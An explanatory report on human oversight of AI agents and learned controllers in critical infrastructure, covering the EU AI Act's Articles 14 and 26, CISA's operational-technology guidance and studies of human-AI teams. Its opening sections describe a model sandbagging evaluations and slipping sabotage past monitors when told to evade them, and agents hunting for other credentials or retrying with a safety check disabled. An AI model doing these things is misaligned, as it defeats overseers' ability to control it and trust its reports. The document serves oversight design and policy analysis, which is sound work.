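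A chain of thought can still be useful if models tend to write down what they are doing. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described reading the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" form of oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this oversight had become less reliable. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

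OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to hide. It found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary text, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. So a model can behave better on average while its written reasoning becomes weaker evidence of how it will behave. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models besides reading their reasoning.

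Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which the model passes data through the same layers several times, so it can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that a model's reasoning is completely hidden from people.

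Checking actions avoids some of this problem. Anthropic's checker is not given the agent's reasoning, so it can stop a dangerous command even if the agent has concealed its purpose. But it can miss a harmful series of commands that each look harmless, even when the agent's reasoning might have revealed their purpose. Checking both actions and reasoning makes sense as long as nobody treats a harmless-looking chain of thought as proof that an action is safe.

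### Limits the agent cannot remove

In tests during 2026, AI agents sometimes acted outside their authorised scope, so limits that work only if the agent cooperates, such as the instruction "do not touch the live database", are not dependable safeguards. Giving the agent an account that has no permission to delete the database is more like the float switch on the water tank, because it does not rely on the agent's cooperation.

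An agent may get around a weak limit simply because it is trying to finish its job, with no hostile intent. Anthropic's log of incidents includes one such agent that hit a login error and started searching for other credentials, and another that failed a safety check and tried again with the check switched off. A company therefore has to keep powerful credentials where the agent cannot find them, store backups under an account that the agent's credentials cannot reach, and prevent the agent from editing its own permissions.

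These restrictions take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that engineers must reconfigure an isolated environment for each new capability, and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. If the restrictions get in the way too often, engineers have the same reason to remove them as they had to stop reading permission requests. It may be easier to keep strict limits on the few irreversible actions, such as deleting a database and its backups, and let the agent work more freely on reversible changes.

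## Legal duties of oversight: the EU AI Act and guidance for industrial control

The limits engineers put on what an AI agent may do to a live system are usually their company's choice. But from December 2027, the EU AI Act will legally require human oversight of some AI systems in the European Union, which it calls high-risk. The Act sets separate duties for the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

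### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, including the amendments of July 2026. The first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, with suitable displays and controls. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies especially to risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so providers cannot use oversight to justify a bad design.

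Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people usually have to confirm a match.

The fourth paragraph contains most of the detail. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

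- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- (b) stay aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

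Clause (c) concerns the system's output and does not require an explanation of how the system arrived at it. A rule requiring that explanation could have excluded many neural networks. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision.

Clauses (a) and (c) correspond roughly to epistemic access, and (d) and (e) to causal power. Clause (b) is the weakest, because people can know about automation bias and still give in to it. The article does not address the overseer's motives or specify how much time an overseer must have.

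### The deployer's duties under Article 26

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI had a working switch but arguably lacked the authority that Article 26 requires.

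*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for stopping the system, but not whether that person has ever practised doing so.

Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A water company can realistically do this only if it has a fallback controller, or enough skilled operators, to run the network for weeks.

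### Which infrastructure the Act covers

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, explain what this means, and the table uses examples from them.

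| Area | Services covered include | Example of a safety component | Example outside the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Cloud computing, data centres, domain names | Fire alarm control in a cloud data centre | Predicting network load |
| Road traffic | Traffic control | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Water | Drinking water, waste water | A pressure sensor in a monitoring system | None given |
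| Gas | Transmission, storage, refining | None given | Predicting pipeline maintenance |
| Heating | District heating and cooling | None given | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Electricity | Generation, transmission, distribution | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability | Forecasting demand |

The list leaves out oil, so this part of the Act would not cover an oil refinery like the one at Milford Haven. It also leaves out the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations.

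Even within these areas, a system counts under the draft only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm, which excludes software that merely improves efficiency. The user must also be an organisation that its government has formally identified as critical. Assessors should consider any backup that could prevent the harm. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls these criteria a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

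The distinctions are hard to apply. Software that detects anomalies on the grid to support decisions about stability is in scope, but software that warns the control room of an impending outage is not, because it only adds to the operators' options. An assistant like those in the grid control rooms could be in or out of scope.

The Act defines a safety component more broadly than the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) does for infrastructure. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, even if safety is not its purpose. In the draft's guidance on regulated products, the Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or carbon monoxide. For infrastructure, the Commission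 considers only whether the system performs a safety function. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this narrower reading because it describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people.

Aviation and rail fall largely under other rules because they already had their own safety laws and regulators. An AI system in an aircraft or train can be high-risk, but Article 2 of the Act exempts it from most of the requirements, including Article 14. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes rules under the aviation and rail laws, such as the rules EASA is preparing for machine learning. The same applies to cars, so "road traffic" covers a city's traffic lights but not a robotaxi.

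### From August 2026 to December 2027

The rules for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

The technical standards were late, which was one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission's guidelines are not final either. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software supplier's page, the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026.

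Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. A private water company could therefore install a learned controller in November 2027 and run it for years without having to comply with Article 14. It is unclear whether retraining the controller on new data would count as a significant change.

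### A learned controller for water pressure

A town's water company might use a learned controller to set the speed of its pumps and the opening of several valves every minute. The controller has to keep the pressure between 2 and 6 bar while using as little electricity as possible. High pressure bursts pipes, and very low pressure can let dirty water in through leaks.

Whether the controller is high-risk depends partly on how its provider describes it. If the provider's documents describe it as an energy optimiser, the draft guidelines suggest that it is not high-risk. If they describe it as preventing burst pipes, it probably is, provided the company is a designated critical entity. A relief valve that opens at 7 bar would count as a backup and might take the controller out of scope again, although the valve doesn't protect against low pressure. The Act could therefore cover a pressure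 sensor that operates no equipment while excluding the controller that runs the pumps.

Suppose this controller is high-risk. Article 14 does not prescribe a design, but this one would fit its clauses.

| Clause | What the provider could build |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | A list of conditions missing from the training data, such as a large fire. A screen with the flow into and out of each district, and pressure readings from gauges that the controller does not use. |
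| (b) Automation bias | Regular drills with simulated faults, which the company runs |
| (c) Interpret | The predicted pressure for the next 30 minutes, with its uncertainty, beside the actual pressure |
| (d) Override | A way to enter a different pump speed at once and explain it later |
| (e) Stop | A button that hands control to a conventional controller |

The separate gauges matter most. Suppose the controller's main sensor freezes at 2.5 bar, and the controller keeps speeding up the pumps to raise the reading. On a screen that shows only this sensor, the pressure looks slightly low but acceptable. An operator who can also see a second gauge at 5.5 bar and rising knows to press the button, even if nobody can explain the neural network's decision.

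The button must not simply cut the power. When the flow in a long pipe changes abruptly, the pressure changes by

density of water × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed

If the wave travels at 1,000 metres a second and the water slows by 0.5 metres a second, the pressure falls by 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 500,000 pascals, or 5 bar. In a pipe at 4 bar, the pressure just after the pumps could drop low enough to draw in dirty water. A "safe state" here means the pumps keep running under simpler control. The pressure wave covers 2 kilometres in 2 seconds, which is too fast for any operator to react, so an automatic limit has to prevent abrupt changes.

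The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. A useful record would include the readings, the command, the limits in force, the version of the model and any override, with the operator's name. At one decision a minute, the legal minimum of six months comes to about 263,000 entries. Six months of records is plenty for investigating a burst pipe but too little for comparing this summer with last summer, which might reveal a slow increase in electricity use. The company would do better to keep at least two years of records.

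### The joint guidance of December 2025

While the Act sets duties for certain systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice to anyone who runs critical infrastructure. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre, two other US agencies, and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

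The agencies use the Purdue model to show where AI is or could be used. They place predictive machine-learning models at levels 0 to 3, from the equipment up to site-wide management. At level 1, for example, a small model in a local controller might detect anomalies or keep a process in a known safe state. At level 3, a model might predict maintenance needs or advise operators. Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, the business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant.

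The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these environments, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Plants can still use language models in other ways. With Honeywell's system for Borouge, for example, experts check what the language model has prepared before the plant uses it, so the experts make the safety decision, provided their check is thorough.

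The agencies state that people are ultimately responsible for safety. They advise companies to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. But nobody can approve a pump speed every minute around the clock. Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. This would be practical for the water controller if, for instance, it needed a person's approval to run the pumps faster than it ever had.

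The agencies recommend a mechanism that returns every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be to trigger this change, and their safety procedures should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. Some equipment now includes AI features as standard, and buyers should negotiate the right to switch them off.

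The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They want operators to stay competent and to check the AI's outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. The guidance sets no minimum number of hours for manual practice.

It also recommends recording the AI's actions under its own identity, so that an investigator can tell whether the AI, a person or another program gave a command. The agencies encourage companies to try tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, but call it an open question whether these tools are adequate for industrial plants.

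### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that required human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies also do harm by making faulty systems appear safe. Because a person will check the algorithm, an agency can adopt one it should have rejected, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the supplier.

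Green would require agencies to justify including an algorithm in a decision at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before they use it. The public or its representatives could then review the proposal.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complains that Article 14 relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. That claim is too strong for infrastructure, since the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed. The policies Green studied also mostly concern decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. The right answer in those cases is often disputed and nobody may ever discover a mistake, whereas a water operator can check a gauge.

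Defenders of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of several layers. Under Article 14, oversight is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after the other requirements, such as risk management, accuracy and robustness, have been applied. An imperfect overseer can still catch some failures that an interlock misses.

This is a good reply if the company knows how much its operators reduce the risk. Suppose an interlock fails in 1 of 100 dangerous situations, and the company assumes that its operators would miss 1 in 10 of those failures. It would expect harm in 1 of 1,000 dangerous situations. But in Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved about 86 percent of the dangerous commands. If the operators missed that many failures, harm would follow in about 1 of 116 dangerous situations. The operators would still reduce the risk slightly, but it would be more than eight times as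 high as the company had estimated, and the company might have relied on that estimate when deciding not to buy a second interlock.

### What experiments say about people and explanations

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

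When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone, apparently because people could not tell when to trust it. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the two together 69 percent.

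A company usually installs a learned controller because it does the job better than its operators, which is the unfavourable case. But these experiments mostly measured average accuracy on many similar questions. An overseer of a water network can leave the ordinary decisions alone and still be useful by preventing one disaster in ten years, which would barely change an average. Operators may also have information that the controller lacks, such as a phone call about a burst main.

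Explanations made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. An earlier experiment suggests a reason. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

Some explanations do help, however. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People blindly accepted the AI's answers less often when explanations made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. For the water controller, this suggests that a predicted pressure the operator can compare with a gauge would be more useful than a list of the sensors that most influenced the neural network.

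More recently, the Commission's own Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, gave about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany an AI's advice on hiring or lending. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training them to understand the AI better would not change that priority.

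A 2025 study of doctors, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, supports the warning about manual skills. It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was not randomised, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may have contributed. But the decline appeared within months, in doctors who still did part of their work without AI.

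None of these people ran a pump, a refinery or a grid, and making hiring decisions is a poor model for responding to a pressure surge. A water company would get the best evidence by testing its own operators. It could insert 20 simulated faults into training shifts without warning and count how many the operators catch in time. If they caught 18, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent, so the company would need to repeat the test over several years. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires such a test, although it would be the most direct way to show that people can "effectively" oversee the system.
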